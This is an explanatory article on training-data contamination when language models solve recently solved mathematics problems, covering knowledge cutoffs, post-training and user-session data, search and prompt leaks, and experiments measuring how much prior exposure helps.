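# Training-data contamination when an AI model solves a problem that humans recently solved

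## Why a recent human solution makes an AI result hard to interpret

Training-data contamination occurs when an AI model's training data includes a problem later used to test the model, the problem's solution, or a close equivalent of either. The concern began with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. People use benchmark scores to measure how well a model handles new questions, but a model can also score well because it saw the questions in training. Language models now prove research-level theorems, so the concern also applies to single results. When a model solves a problem that people solved shortly before, it may have worked out the answer itself, or the answer may have come from the human solution.

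Suppose that a group of mathematicians posts a paper in April with the first proof of some theorem, and in October a company releases a new language model. Given only the statement of the theorem, the model writes a complete, correct proof. The model may be able to do mathematics at this level, or the April paper may have been in its training data and the model may have reproduced roughly what the mathematicians wrote. It is often impossible to tell which from the proof alone, because both could lead to the same proof.

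In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, which scored 91.33% on 49 problems from ArXivMath, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. ArXivMath is a benchmark of research-level questions taken each month from the abstracts of new papers. Mathematicians posted the abstracts for these 49 problems in June 2026, and the model's training data also runs to June 2026. Anthropic wrote that the data might include some of the abstracts and that it had not checked. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.73% on the same problems. The gap is a little over two problems, so two or three memorized abstracts would be enough to produce it. There is no evidence that this happened, but nobody has ruled it out.

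### Training, and the date at which it stops

A mathematical result can enter a language model's training at either of two stages, pretraining or post-training. The model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs text through the model. At every point, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for another of its models, Claude Opus 5, puts the amount of text at more than ten trillion tokens. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on selected examples, people's judgements of its answers, and practice problems with rewards for good solutions.

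Each training text slightly changes the model's weights and is not stored as a document. The model may become able to reproduce a passage almost word for word if it recurs often in the training data. A passage that occurs once may leave behind a usable idea, a turn of phrase or nothing detectable. The weights also don't record which text caused which change, so a model that reproduces a proof from its weights cannot look up where the proof came from.

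Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data ends. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and warns that the models may not know of later events. This suggests a simple rule in which a success is trusted if the human paper appeared after the cutoff and distrusted otherwise. If the October model has a June cutoff, its success would be distrusted because the human paper appeared in April.

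The rule is a decent first pass, but the cutoff date is less precise than it looks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* specification page lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff" separately. The two dates are the same for this model, but listing both suggests that they can differ. For Opus 5, Anthropic disclosed that the training corpus combines datasets with different end dates, and that it collected some of the data as late as July 2026, the month it released the model.

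Researchers at Google DeepMind faced the same difficulty with the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for school students. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) reported that a version of their model Gemini Deep Think had solved hard problems from the 2024 and 2025 contests. The model's cutoff fell between the two contests, so they warned that it might have seen the 2024 problems. The 2025 contest took place after the cutoff but had been public for six months, and they declined to claim that the model had never seen the problem it solved. An outsider who knows only the published cutoff date should be at least as careful as the developer's own staff.

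### Recalling, adapting and deriving

A model could arrive at the April theorem in three ways. It *recalls* a solution when it reproduces one from its training data, word for word or in paraphrase. It *adapts* when it takes the decisive idea from earlier work on a different problem and fits it to this one. It *derives* when it reaches the decisive idea from general knowledge, such as definitions, standard theorems and common techniques, without relying on an earlier solution or a closely related one.

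Suppose the April proof depends on one unexpected auxiliary function, and everything after it is routine. A model that recalls reproduces the function from the April paper. A model that adapts modifies a similar function from a 2019 paper on a related question. A model that derives tries several candidates, discards those that fail and arrives at one that works. The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. Adaptation is legitimate, and human mathematicians do it all the time, but it is a different achievement from derivation and gives different evidence about how the model would do on a problem with no similar published work to adapt.

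Models do adapt existing proofs, sometimes very closely. In *Beyond Correctness*, Porto (2026) recounts what human judges found in the second round of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set AI systems research problems whose solutions they had not published. The systems did better when a problem resembled a published result. In several cases they translated an existing proof, keeping its terminology and notation line by line, and did not cite it. They could hardly have recalled the unpublished solutions, but a published proof of a similar result was enough to work from.

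Recall is harder to detect because a model's visible reasoning need not reveal it. In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on 700 of Paul Erdős's questions that a public database listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent correctly solved four for which people later found existing solutions in the literature. The team read the logs of the agent's reasoning to make sure that it had not taken the answers directly from the published solutions. Such logs are good evidence of what an agent looked up but weak evidence of what its weights already contained. The team conceded that the agent could still have absorbed the solutions in training or through an intermediate source, a danger they called "subconscious plagiarism".

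### Contamination as a confound

Definitions of contamination vary. In *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024) use the standard definition, in which evaluation data gets into a pretraining corpus and compromises the results. They note that this can also happen during fine-tuning, a form of post-training. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no unified definition and extends the term to contamination after a model's release. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) stresses that contamination includes more than verbatim copies. In one set of experiments, masked or noisy versions of test examples raised performance almost as much as clean data did.

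For a single research problem, only the broad reading of "contamination" is useful. The main concern is a proof in the training data, which may appear in other notation, inside a more general theorem or in someone's lecture notes. A copy of the theorem's statement alone would do little harm, since mathematicians may have been stating it as a conjecture for decades. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, use "soft contamination" to mean training on text that matches a test item in content but not in wording. Contamination is one form of exposure, which covers any contact between a model and a human solution, including through a search tool or the prompt.

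Spiesberger and colleagues also describe such duplicates as a potential confounder of benchmark scores. A confounder is a second cause that could produce the same observation as the cause being tested. It weakens the observation as evidence for the tested cause but does not rule that cause out.

Exposure to published solutions increases along with ability from one model to the next. The October model is probably better at mathematics than the model its developer released a year earlier, but it has also learned from another year of text, possibly including the April paper. If the old model failed and the new one succeeded, that comparison can't show whether the cause was greater ability or exposure to the solution.

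### Why recently solved problems are a special case

Popular benchmarks give investigators a lot of evidence about contamination. Their questions are in public datasets, and people copy them across the web. By June 2024, Sainz and colleagues had collected 566 reports, covering 91 datasets, on whether particular corpora or models were contaminated. A benchmark also has hundreds or thousands of questions, so an investigator can compare a model's results on the contaminated questions with its results on the rest.

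A theorem proved last April gives an investigator much less evidence to work with. The proof may exist only in a preprint, a talk abstract and a blog post. With so few copies, the model is less likely to have memorized it, but the investigator also has fewer strings to search for and weaker signs of memorization to detect. The model's success on one problem also can't be averaged with other results. The publication date can add further uncertainty about whether the proof was in the training data. A paper published five years before the training cutoff is very likely in the corpus, and one published a year after it almost certainly is not, but one published two months before it may or may not be, depending on when a crawler last visited the page.

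Searching a model's training data would show whether it included the human solution, but the developers of the strongest models do not let outsiders do this. Spiesberger and colleagues could search for duplicates directly in Olmo 3's training data because it is open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies disclose least about their training data, their computing power, and what happens after release. The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may reflect new indicators and newly included companies, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* page also records poor scores on training data in 2023 and 2024.

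European law requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin assessed 80 of these summaries for its *GPAI Training Transparency* project and found vague and incomplete information. Even a conscientious summary would not help much in establishing whether a model was trained on the April paper. In its summary for Opus 5, Anthropic discloses that it crawled "math sites" but does not list the sites or pages.

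### A worked example

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much possible exposure should lower one's opinion of a model. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Here, a capable model is one that could solve problems of this kind without drawing on a human solution. Suppose a capable model solves the April problem with probability 0.8, while an incapable model solves it with probability 0.6 if it was exposed to the human proof and never otherwise. If *e* is the probability of exposure, an incapable model succeeds with probability 0.6 × *e*. A success is therefore 0.8 / (0.6 × *e*) times as probable from a capable model as from an incapable one. This number is the likelihood ratio.

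If *e* = 0.5, there is an even chance that the paper was in the training data. An incapable model then succeeds with probability 0.3, so success favours capability by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7 to 1. If *e* = 0.02, as for an unpublished proof, an incapable model succeeds with probability 0.012, and the ratio is about 67 to 1.

Under Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds by one of these likelihood ratios gives the updated odds. Someone who initially thinks the model is 20% likely to be capable has prior odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. At *e* = 0.5, the odds become 0.25 × 2.67 = 0.67, a probability of 40%. At *e* = 0.02, they become about 16.7, a probability of 94%.

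| Probability of exposure | Success favours capability by | Belief in capability after a success (prior 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 67 to 1 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 13 to 1 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 25% |

The formula uses exposure only after multiplying it by 0.6, the chance that exposure is enough. If a single copy of a proof let an incapable model succeed 6% of the time instead of 60%, belief after a success at *e* = 0.5 would be 87%, and most of the worry would go away. Interpreting a success therefore requires knowing both whether the solution reached the model and how much it would have helped.

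The value of *e* matters much less when the model fails. Belief in its capability then drops from 20% to about 7% at *e* = 0.5 and to about 5% at *e* = 0.02.

The example simplifies by treating exposure as independent of capability and keeping the capable model's probability at 0.8 whether or not it saw the paper. The 40% is the probability that the model is capable. It doesn't establish how the model produced this particular proof, since a capable model may still have recalled it.

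### Correct, new, unaided

People who announce that a model has solved a problem may be claiming that the solution is correct, that it is new, or that the model could have found it unaided. These claims need different kinds of evidence.

Correctness is often the easiest thing to establish about an AI result. Porto cites the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question open since 1939, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced in July 2026 after finding it with a language model's help. Checking it takes seconds of symbolic calculation, and machine-checked versions appeared within hours in Lean and Isabelle, two languages in which a computer can verify a proof. Such a check cannot show whether a proof is new or decades old.

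Showing that a result is new requires a literature search, which can be laborious. In Feng and colleagues' study of Erdős problems, the count of autonomous solutions that looked new fell from as many as nine to four. Every reduction came from checking the literature rather than from finding mathematical errors. Contamination misleads checkers when the earlier work is obscure, because a model can reproduce an argument that none of them has read, and they then mistake it for a discovery.

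Whether a model solved a problem unaided depends on the history of the model and of the particular run. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) shows that evidence of correctness, novelty and unaided ability can arrive separately. A Lean proof established that the solution was correct. A contributor with a strong record of finding earlier solutions to such problems searched for one and found none. Some people believed that the AI's output rested on a human's observation, and the mathematician Terence Tao helped settle that question by vouching for the system's autonomy. Yet Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for the result, stresses in the Feng and colleagues study that the argument closely follows earlier human ones, and it appears to draw on work by Carl Pomerance. Although nobody had prompted the system with the idea or published the solution, the system seems to have adapted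 existing arguments more than derived a new one. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) describes similar questions about earlier human work surrounding OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result.

A result can also lack novelty even though the AI produced it unaided. Feng and colleagues propose rating AI results separately for mathematical significance and for the AI's share of the work, and they rate three of their own Erdős solutions as essentially autonomous but of negligible novelty. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes a more extreme case, "MathZero", an imagined system that receives only the foundations of mathematics and must rediscover the rest. Even if humans already knew everything it proved, its results would still count as autonomous discovery, because its builders would know exactly what they had given it.

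The proof of last April's theorem is correct. The theorem is not new, although a proof by a different route might be. It is not known whether the October model could have found the proof unaided, and the existence of the April paper does not show that it couldn't.

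## How a recent human result reaches a model

The April proof could affect the October model's answer in six ways. The developer may have trained the model on the proof in pretraining, in post-training, or through a user's conversation with one of its products. A stated cutoff date usually covers only pretraining. During the test, the model may find the proof with a search tool, or the person running the test may put part of it in the prompt. That person may also try harder, or try different things, if they know that a proof exists.

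### Pretraining text

A proof often exists in several texts before a journal publishes it. Its authors may give a talk and have their slides posted online, and other mathematicians may discuss the proof on a forum. The authors post a preprint and later revise it, perhaps to repair a gap. Someone may translate the proof into Lean and keep the code in a public repository. A crawler can collect any of these texts for a pretraining corpus. The Lean version shares little wording with the paper, so a developer who searched the corpus for the paper's sentences would probably miss it.

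Models pick up details of public repositories. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites an experiment in which models had to name the faulty file given only a description of the bug. They reached up to 76% accuracy on projects from a popular benchmark, but only up to 53% on other projects.

A paper's publication date is a poor guide to when its content became available. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on recent biomedical studies, dates each study by its earliest appearance on a preprint server, on a journal's website or in print. This rule excluded 95 candidate papers that had earlier preprints.

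Parts of a result can enter a model's training data before even the earliest date of the paper itself. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examines a fact-checking benchmark whose source articles all appeared after the models' cutoffs. Some of the claims still showed strong signs of contamination in all six models tested, either because they referred to older facts or because a model could settle them by combining several older facts. Similarly, if a theorem's authors published the decisive lemma two years before the April paper, a model with a cutoff between the two papers could have trained on the lemma.

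Usually only the developer can search the pretraining text for the proof. An evaluator without that access can't rule out contamination by telling the model to ignore everything published after some date. *BioStudyBench* rejected this method, citing evidence that models still use later knowledge when it is relevant to the question.

### Post-training and the stated cutoff

Huang (2026), in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, explains why a test can be contaminated even if it postdates a model's cutoff. Huang built an agent, here a program that calls a model several times and combines its answers, on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In each of five runs, the agent got full marks on the three theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, a contest for school students. The model's stated cutoff was January 2025. Contestants sat the theory exam on 21 July 2025,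 about six months later, and Google released the model on 19 February 2026, about seven months after the exam.

Huang considers it too optimistic to conclude from the model's knowledge cutoff that there was no contamination. Pretraining is so expensive that developers commonly build several successive models on one pretrained model and give each of them new post-training. "Knowledge cutoff" has no public definition, but most people take it to mean the last day the developer collected pretraining data. A new model can therefore have an old cutoff and much newer post-training data. Huang sees nothing unethical in this, but it creates a risk of contamination whenever the test became public before the model did.

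There is no evidence that Google trained the model on the exam. Huang also notes that Gemini 3 Deep Think, which seems to run on the same underlying model, scored only 87.7% on these problems. If both systems had the same exposure to the exam, exposure alone did not produce the perfect score. But the comparison is imprecise, because an AI judge graded Deep Think while Huang relied on human grading. It also can't show how either system would do on an exam that neither could have been exposed to.

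Where developers publish separate dates for pretraining and post-training data, the gap can be several months. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, the pretraining data of Nemotron 3 Ultra runs to September 2025 and its post-training data to May 2026. The supplemental training of Grok 4.6 included data generated as late as June 2026. *Vibenix* (2026), a paper on AI agents that package software, lists a knowledge cutoff of February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, with post-training data up to July 2025. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, it lists a cutoff of 31 May 2024 and a release date of 7 August 2025, but reports finding no separate date for post-training. The cutoff and release are more than 14 months apart, and outsiders can't tell what data OpenAI added in that time.

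*LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests what a model knows to estimate where its training data ends, found several models with more than one partial cutoff, possibly one for each stage of training. Official cutoff dates can also be hard to establish. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no stated cutoff for DeepSeek, Qwen or Z.ai in the sources it examined, while *BioStudyBench*, from the same month, lists developer-published dates for models from all three.

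A cutoff is still useful because, if a paper and everything leading up to it appeared well after that date, most of the pretraining text very probably does not contain it. But the paper may still be in the post-training data. A paper's appearance before the cutoff also does not show that the model was trained on it, because a stated boundary "does not enumerate all training documents" (*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, 2026).

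The release date is a safer limit than the cutoff. If a developer publishes a model's weights, nothing written afterwards can be in them. *LLMLagBench* warns that the release date is less reliable for models available only through a company's programming interface (API). The company may update such a model later, so an evaluator should record which version answered and on what day.

Post-training data is also harder to check than pretraining text. A contractor may turn a theorem into a practice problem, or another model may rewrite the proof as a worked example. The developer would then have to search for the idea of the proof, because its original wording is gone.

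### Users' own sessions

Mathematicians now paste drafts into AI products, ask for help with lemmas and have the model check calculations, sometimes months before they tell anyone else about the result. If the company behind the product trains on these sessions, a later model may learn from a proof that has never been public. Even if the mathematicians are careful to avoid this, a colleague or referee may paste the manuscript into a chatbot to get a summary.

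Whether a company may train on a session depends mainly on the type of account. In early December 2026, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) set out the rules for consumers. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) cover its API. Anthropic's consumer page refers business users to separate terms, which also cover the API, according to Anthropic's *Data policies* page. BAA Atlas' *Does Claude train on your data?*, a third-party guide, reports that Anthropic does not train on business or API data.

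| Company | Consumer accounts | Business accounts | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on ChatGPT and Codex content unless the user opts out | No training by default | No training by default; organizations can opt in |
| Anthropic | May train on chats and coding sessions if the user allows it | No training, according to BAA Atlas | No training, according to BAA Atlas |
| Google | Trains on Gemini chats and uploads while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Different terms may apply to work and school accounts | May train on unpaid use, but not on paid use |

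Google's paid API terms also apply to unpaid use in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. All three companies offer temporary or incognito chats that they do not use to improve their models.

Consumer opt-outs from training have exceptions that matter for unpublished mathematics. OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, even if the user has opted out. When a user gives feedback, Google collects it along with up to the last 24 hours of chats, even when Keep Activity is off. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) found that at least two chatbot providers let one such click override an opt-out without warning. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for training on "full environments", and opting out in ChatGPT does not change it. Anthropic may use conversations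 flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team.

Whether a conversation can be used for training also depends on timing. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after a user opts out, but that promise does not cover earlier ones. Anthropic excludes earlier chats as well as new ones from future training, according to *Does Anthropic train on your data*, another third-party guide, but opting out does not affect training runs that have already started. Anthropic introduced training on consumer chats under a policy that took effect on 8 October 2025, so sessions on personal Claude accounts before that date fell under different rules from later ones.

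Evaluators can also reveal their test problems and answers to a model's developer by sharing data. OpenAI, for example, invites organizations to share their API traffic and evaluation data, which may then inform future training.

Neither the user nor the company can easily trace a particular text afterwards. The user doesn't know whether the company trained on it. The company has the training data, but OpenAI, for example, disconnects conversations from user accounts before using them, according to its *Privacy designed with intelligence*. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had used Codex for work related to OpenAI's September 2026 proof on the Navier–Stokes equations. After the proof, OpenAI conceded in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it could not rule out that their de-identified data had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

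The group theorist Andreas Thom raised a similar question about OpenAI's construction of the first non-sofic group, announced on 1 August 2026. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), Thom and a colleague had spent months working on related problems in ChatGPT. Thom asked OpenAI researchers whether those chats had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked. One researcher replied that this had not happened, but Thom argues that the reply covered only direct access. Thom had switched off training on 29 June, which does not rule out the use of earlier chats. Thom does not claim to have proof and has asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial.

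### Web search and cached pages

A search tool can let the model read the whole human proof while it is answering. The training cutoff does not matter in this case, because the model can read anything that is online on the day of the test. Search is also more dependable than training, because the model can consult the text instead of having to remember the decisive step.

Huang disabled web search for the physics exam but could not do so for Gemini 3 Deep Think. The Gemini app had no apparent way to turn search off, and Google had not made the model generally available through its API. Blocking a few obvious websites would not have been enough either, because in February 2026 an unofficial site had the official solutions, which were still missing from the contest's own website.

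Some evaluators give the model a saved copy of the web or filter search results by date. A saved copy contains only what was online when it was made, so its date matters more than the date of the test. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents could read a cached version of the internet, but the company's announcement does not give the date of that copy. *IdeaScientist* (2026) restricts retrieval in its evaluation to papers published before 1 January 2026, but acknowledges that such a filter does not control what the model learned in training.

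Evaluators are well placed to know whether the agent found the proof through search, because they can log every query it makes and every page it opens. Outsiders can check only if the evaluators publish the logs.

### The prompt

An evaluator can unintentionally reveal part of a solution. Attaching the April preprint as background is an obvious leak, but attaching an older paper that the preprint builds on also helps the model by narrowing the search to one method. Even the problem statement can contain a hint. Asking the model to "prove that every such function is bounded" reveals that the claim is true, whereas asking it to "determine whether every such function is bounded" does not. If the preprint covers only functions of two variables, an evaluator who asks about exactly that case has chosen the version that people know how to solve.

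Preparing a problem for a model involves many small decisions of this kind. Huang converted the physics exam from PDF by hand to avoid reading errors, and took care not to change the meaning or add hints. Huang also corrected mistakes in the exam. One graph contradicted another figure about whether a light source was moving away or closer, so Huang reversed the graph's horizontal axis. This was a reasonable repair, but it removed a contradiction that the contestants had faced.

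Huang had found the mistakes by asking Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview itself to review the problems and the official solutions. This did not contaminate the agent's later runs, because a conversation does not change a model's weights and those runs started without the review in their prompts. The official solutions could have reached the later runs this way only if Google had trained on the review and Huang had then tested an updated model.

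The prompt is the easiest route for outsiders to check, provided that the evaluator publishes every prompt, including follow-ups and instructions that users don't normally see. Huang published the agent's code with all its prompts.

### What the evaluator knows

An evaluator who knows that people have solved a problem is more likely to choose it and less likely to give up on it. This can change the outcome even if the model receives only the problem statement. The effect is a confound but not exposure, because no part of the solution reaches the model.

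Suppose each independent attempt by the October model has a 2% chance of producing a correct proof. An evaluator who thinks the problem is open might stop after ten attempts, which give an 18% chance of at least one correct proof. An evaluator who has read the April paper might run 200, which give a 98% chance. The same model would look far more capable in the second case.

Evaluators also adjust their methods to the problem. Huang's agent wrote four draft solutions for each part of the second physics problem but only two for the other problems, which Huang considered relatively easy. Huang used fewer drafts on those to save time and money, and expected that more would not have hurt. An evaluator unfamiliar with the problems would not have known which ones could be given fewer drafts.

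OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September 2026 after hearing rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved. It ran its agents on all the open Millennium problems and gave different versions of each problem to different groups of agents, so the initial prompts did not reveal which version was solvable. The rumors still influenced when OpenAI started and which problems it tried.

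Often only the evaluators know what they had heard about the human result and when, and a transcript of the model's work will not include this. They can make their results easier to interpret by reporting how many problems they tried and how many attempts they made, including the failures.

### The April theorem, date by date

The table follows the April theorem from its first draft to the test. "Open" means the proof, or part of it, could pass along that route at that time. In the last column, "open" means an evaluator could learn of the result. The example assumes the developer trains on some user sessions during post-training and does not change the model after release.

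| Date | Event | Pretraining | Post-training | User sessions | Search | Prompt | Evaluator's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | An author works out the key lemma in a chatbot | closed | closed | open | closed | closed | closed |
| February | First talk; slides go online | open | open | open | closed | closed | open |
| April | Preprint | open | open | open | closed | closed | open |
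| 30 June | Stated cutoff | closes | open | open | closed | closed | open |
| August | Revised preprint and Lean code | closed | open | open | closed | closed | open |
| September | Post-training ends | closed | closes | closes | closed | closed | open |
| October | Release | closed | closed | closed | closed | closed | open |
| November | Test | closed | closed | closed | open | open | open |

The August revision came too late for pretraining, but the developer could have used it in post-training, and a reader could have pasted it into a chatbot. In November, a search tool could find the slides, both versions of the preprint and the Lean code. The evaluator can block two of the November routes by turning search off and giving the model only a neutrally worded statement, but these steps don't remove what the model learned before October.

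Suppose the first preprint had instead appeared in August, after the June cutoff. The proof could still have reached the model, because the February slides were online in time for pretraining and the preprint would have appeared before post-training ended. Someone who compared only the preprint's date with the cutoff would wrongly conclude that the model could not have seen the proof. The same problem affects comparisons of a model's results before and after its cutoff.

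Delaying the preprint until after the October release would keep the paper out of the model's training data, but that data could still include the slides and, if the author's settings allowed training, the lemma from the January chat. A search for the earliest public trace of the theorem would find the slides but not the chat.

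## How much prior exposure helps a model

The worked example above assumed that a model that could not prove the April theorem unaided would have a 60% chance of proving it once the human proof had reached the model. The true figure depends on how much of the proof reached the model and, if it came through training, how much the weights retained. Researchers have measured both, though mostly with small models and short questions.

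### From the whole proof to the bare news

A model may have met the complete proof, a piece of it, or only a remark that somebody has proved the theorem.

| What reached the model | In the April example | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The full proof | The preprint | Recall the steps, or recall the idea and redo the routine parts |
| A paraphrase | Lean code, or lecture notes in other notation | Recognize the theorem and translate the argument |
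| The key lemma | A forum post describing the auxiliary function | Work out how the lemma gives the theorem |
| The method, used on a similar problem | The 2019 paper with a similar function | See that the method applies, and modify it |
| The fact that the theorem is true | A talk announcement | Find the whole proof, but without looking for counterexamples |

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) introduces a way to measure this kind of help in bits. A model generates multiple-choice questions to work towards a research idea, and assigns a probability to each answer in advance. A second model, which has access to the idea, picks the right answers. An answer that was given probability *p* counts as −log₂ *p* bits of help, so a surprising answer counts for more than an expected one. If the model reaches the idea after *K* bits of help, it would reach it without help with probability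 at least 2⁻ᴷ, because it could have picked the same answers by chance. Ten bits of help can therefore multiply the probability of success by at most about 1,000.

The same reasoning limits the value of knowing that the April theorem is true. If the model assigns equal probability to the theorem being true or false, learning that it is true provides one bit of information. Without knowing this, the model could pick a side at random and be right half the time, so knowing it can at most double the model's chance of finding a proof. Knowing which auxiliary function to use provides about ten bits if the model would otherwise try that function only once in a thousand attempts. Knowing that a proof exists is also different from remembering it. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) reports a test on randomly sampled conjectures in which some responses began with a statement that people had already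 proved the conjecture but did not simply reproduce the proof.

An idea takes far less information to convey than the text that contains it. Wen and colleagues tested five models on the core ideas of 87 deep-learning papers from May to September 2026. GLM 5.3 needed a median of 102 bits to recover the idea and 1,147 bits to reproduce a summary of it word for word. The best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed 70 bits to recover the idea. Another language model judged whether the ideas matched. None of the ideas was a proof, so the figures don't apply directly to theorems, but they do suggest that a model could retain the useful part of a paper without being able to recite any of it.

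Experiments that put hints in the prompt give a rough upper limit on how much a remembered fragment could help, because the model does not need to recall the hint. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) supplied the theorem needed for each of 200 inequality problems, and accuracy rose by up to 11%. In *HintMR* (2026), a series of hints from a larger model helped small models much more. One gained 48 percentage points on one benchmark, reaching 69%, and another went from 0% to 45%. The two studies used different models and problems, so the difference between their results does not show how much more a series of hints helps than a single theorem.

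Hints can also make a model perform worse. *MathAdv* (2026) gave plain-language hints to models writing proofs in Lean. Two general-purpose DeepSeek models improved, but two specialized provers did substantially worse. All of these experiments used exercises with known answers. Being given a key lemma may help more in research, where finding it can be most of the work.

### The same content in different words

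Spiesberger and colleagues measured soft contamination by looking for "semantic duplicates" of benchmark questions. A training text counts as a duplicate if it poses the same task or a more general one, or if it supplies the insight needed to solve the task. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. Software first listed the training texts closest in meaning to each question, and a language model then judged which were duplicates.

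Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. The best of the standard filters that developers use to remove test questions caught only 6.5% of these duplicates. Harder CodeForces problems were less likely to have duplicates. A new research theorem, which few people have written about, should have even fewer.

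The team then trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half of each benchmark, each paired with a worked solution from a stronger model, and tested it on both halves. In the table, "seen" questions are those whose duplicates were in this extra training. Ranges show results across several ways of producing the duplicates.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | After exact duplicates (seen / unseen) | After semantic duplicates (seen / unseen) |
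|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66% | 88% / 87% | 86–88% / 86–88% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 37% | 48% / 43% | 28–39% / 28–37% |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 46% | 63% / 49% | 55% / 54% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose as much on unseen questions as on seen ones, so the model had mostly learned how to handle this type of question, not just memorized answers. Its score on a second set of detective stories did not change. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern "shallow generalization", though the second test is weak evidence because the model scored close to chance on it throughout. MBPP was an exception, since training on its semantic duplicates also raised the score on a related programming benchmark from 55% to 67%. Training on texts similar only in topic did not help on any of the three benchmarks.

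These doses were large. To test a realistic one, the team estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question, and applied that rate to MuSR. They made four semantic duplicates of each of 125 questions and mixed these 500 texts into a training set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the set, three models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on unseen questions than copies trained without the duplicates. But with ten passes over four duplicates, the models encountered each seen question 40 times, far more than one would expect for a single preprint in pretraining. Part of Olmo 3's advantage also came from the copy without duplicates getting worse during training.

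Two pretraining experiments found much less benefit when the wording was altered. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of contest problems with solutions. The gains from contamination disappeared when the team reworded the problems but kept the numbers. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, into the training data, and the models could not answer the original questions.

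The same Hubble project got the opposite result with biographies. Given only a person's name, a model trained on varied paraphrases of a biography supplied the facts more accurately than one trained on exact copies, provided the biography appeared many times. Varied wording can therefore make knowledge easier for a model to use. The models that failed on reworded mathematics had at most 344 million weights and solved almost none of the reworded problems, with or without contamination. Models that weak can do little with a proof except repeat it. A frontier model can follow the argument, so the rewording experiments probably understate how much a paraphrase would help it.

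### Copies, timing and model size

Researchers measure the effect of repetition by inserting test items into a training corpus a known number of times and comparing the trained model with one that never saw them. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) did this for translation in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 325 billion tokens and inserted each test sentence 1, 10 or 100 times. Their main measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation.

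Adding sentences with their translations to the training data raised scores by up to 30 BLEU points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller one. More copies gave larger gains on average, and even one copy affected the larger model more than the smaller one. Adding only the original sentences, or only the translations, had small and inconsistent effects. This fits the earlier point that a copy of the April theorem's statement without its proof would do little harm.

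Exposure also did not help with languages that were absent from the rest of the training data. Scores for Yoruba, for example, stayed close to zero even with 100 copies. The models needed some ability in a language before exposure to the answers could improve their scores.

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with a mixture of seven question-answering benchmarks. The table shows accuracy by the number of times a question appeared in the training data.

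| Model size | Never | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 42% | 48% | 57% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion weights | 52% | 68% | 82% | 92% | 95% |

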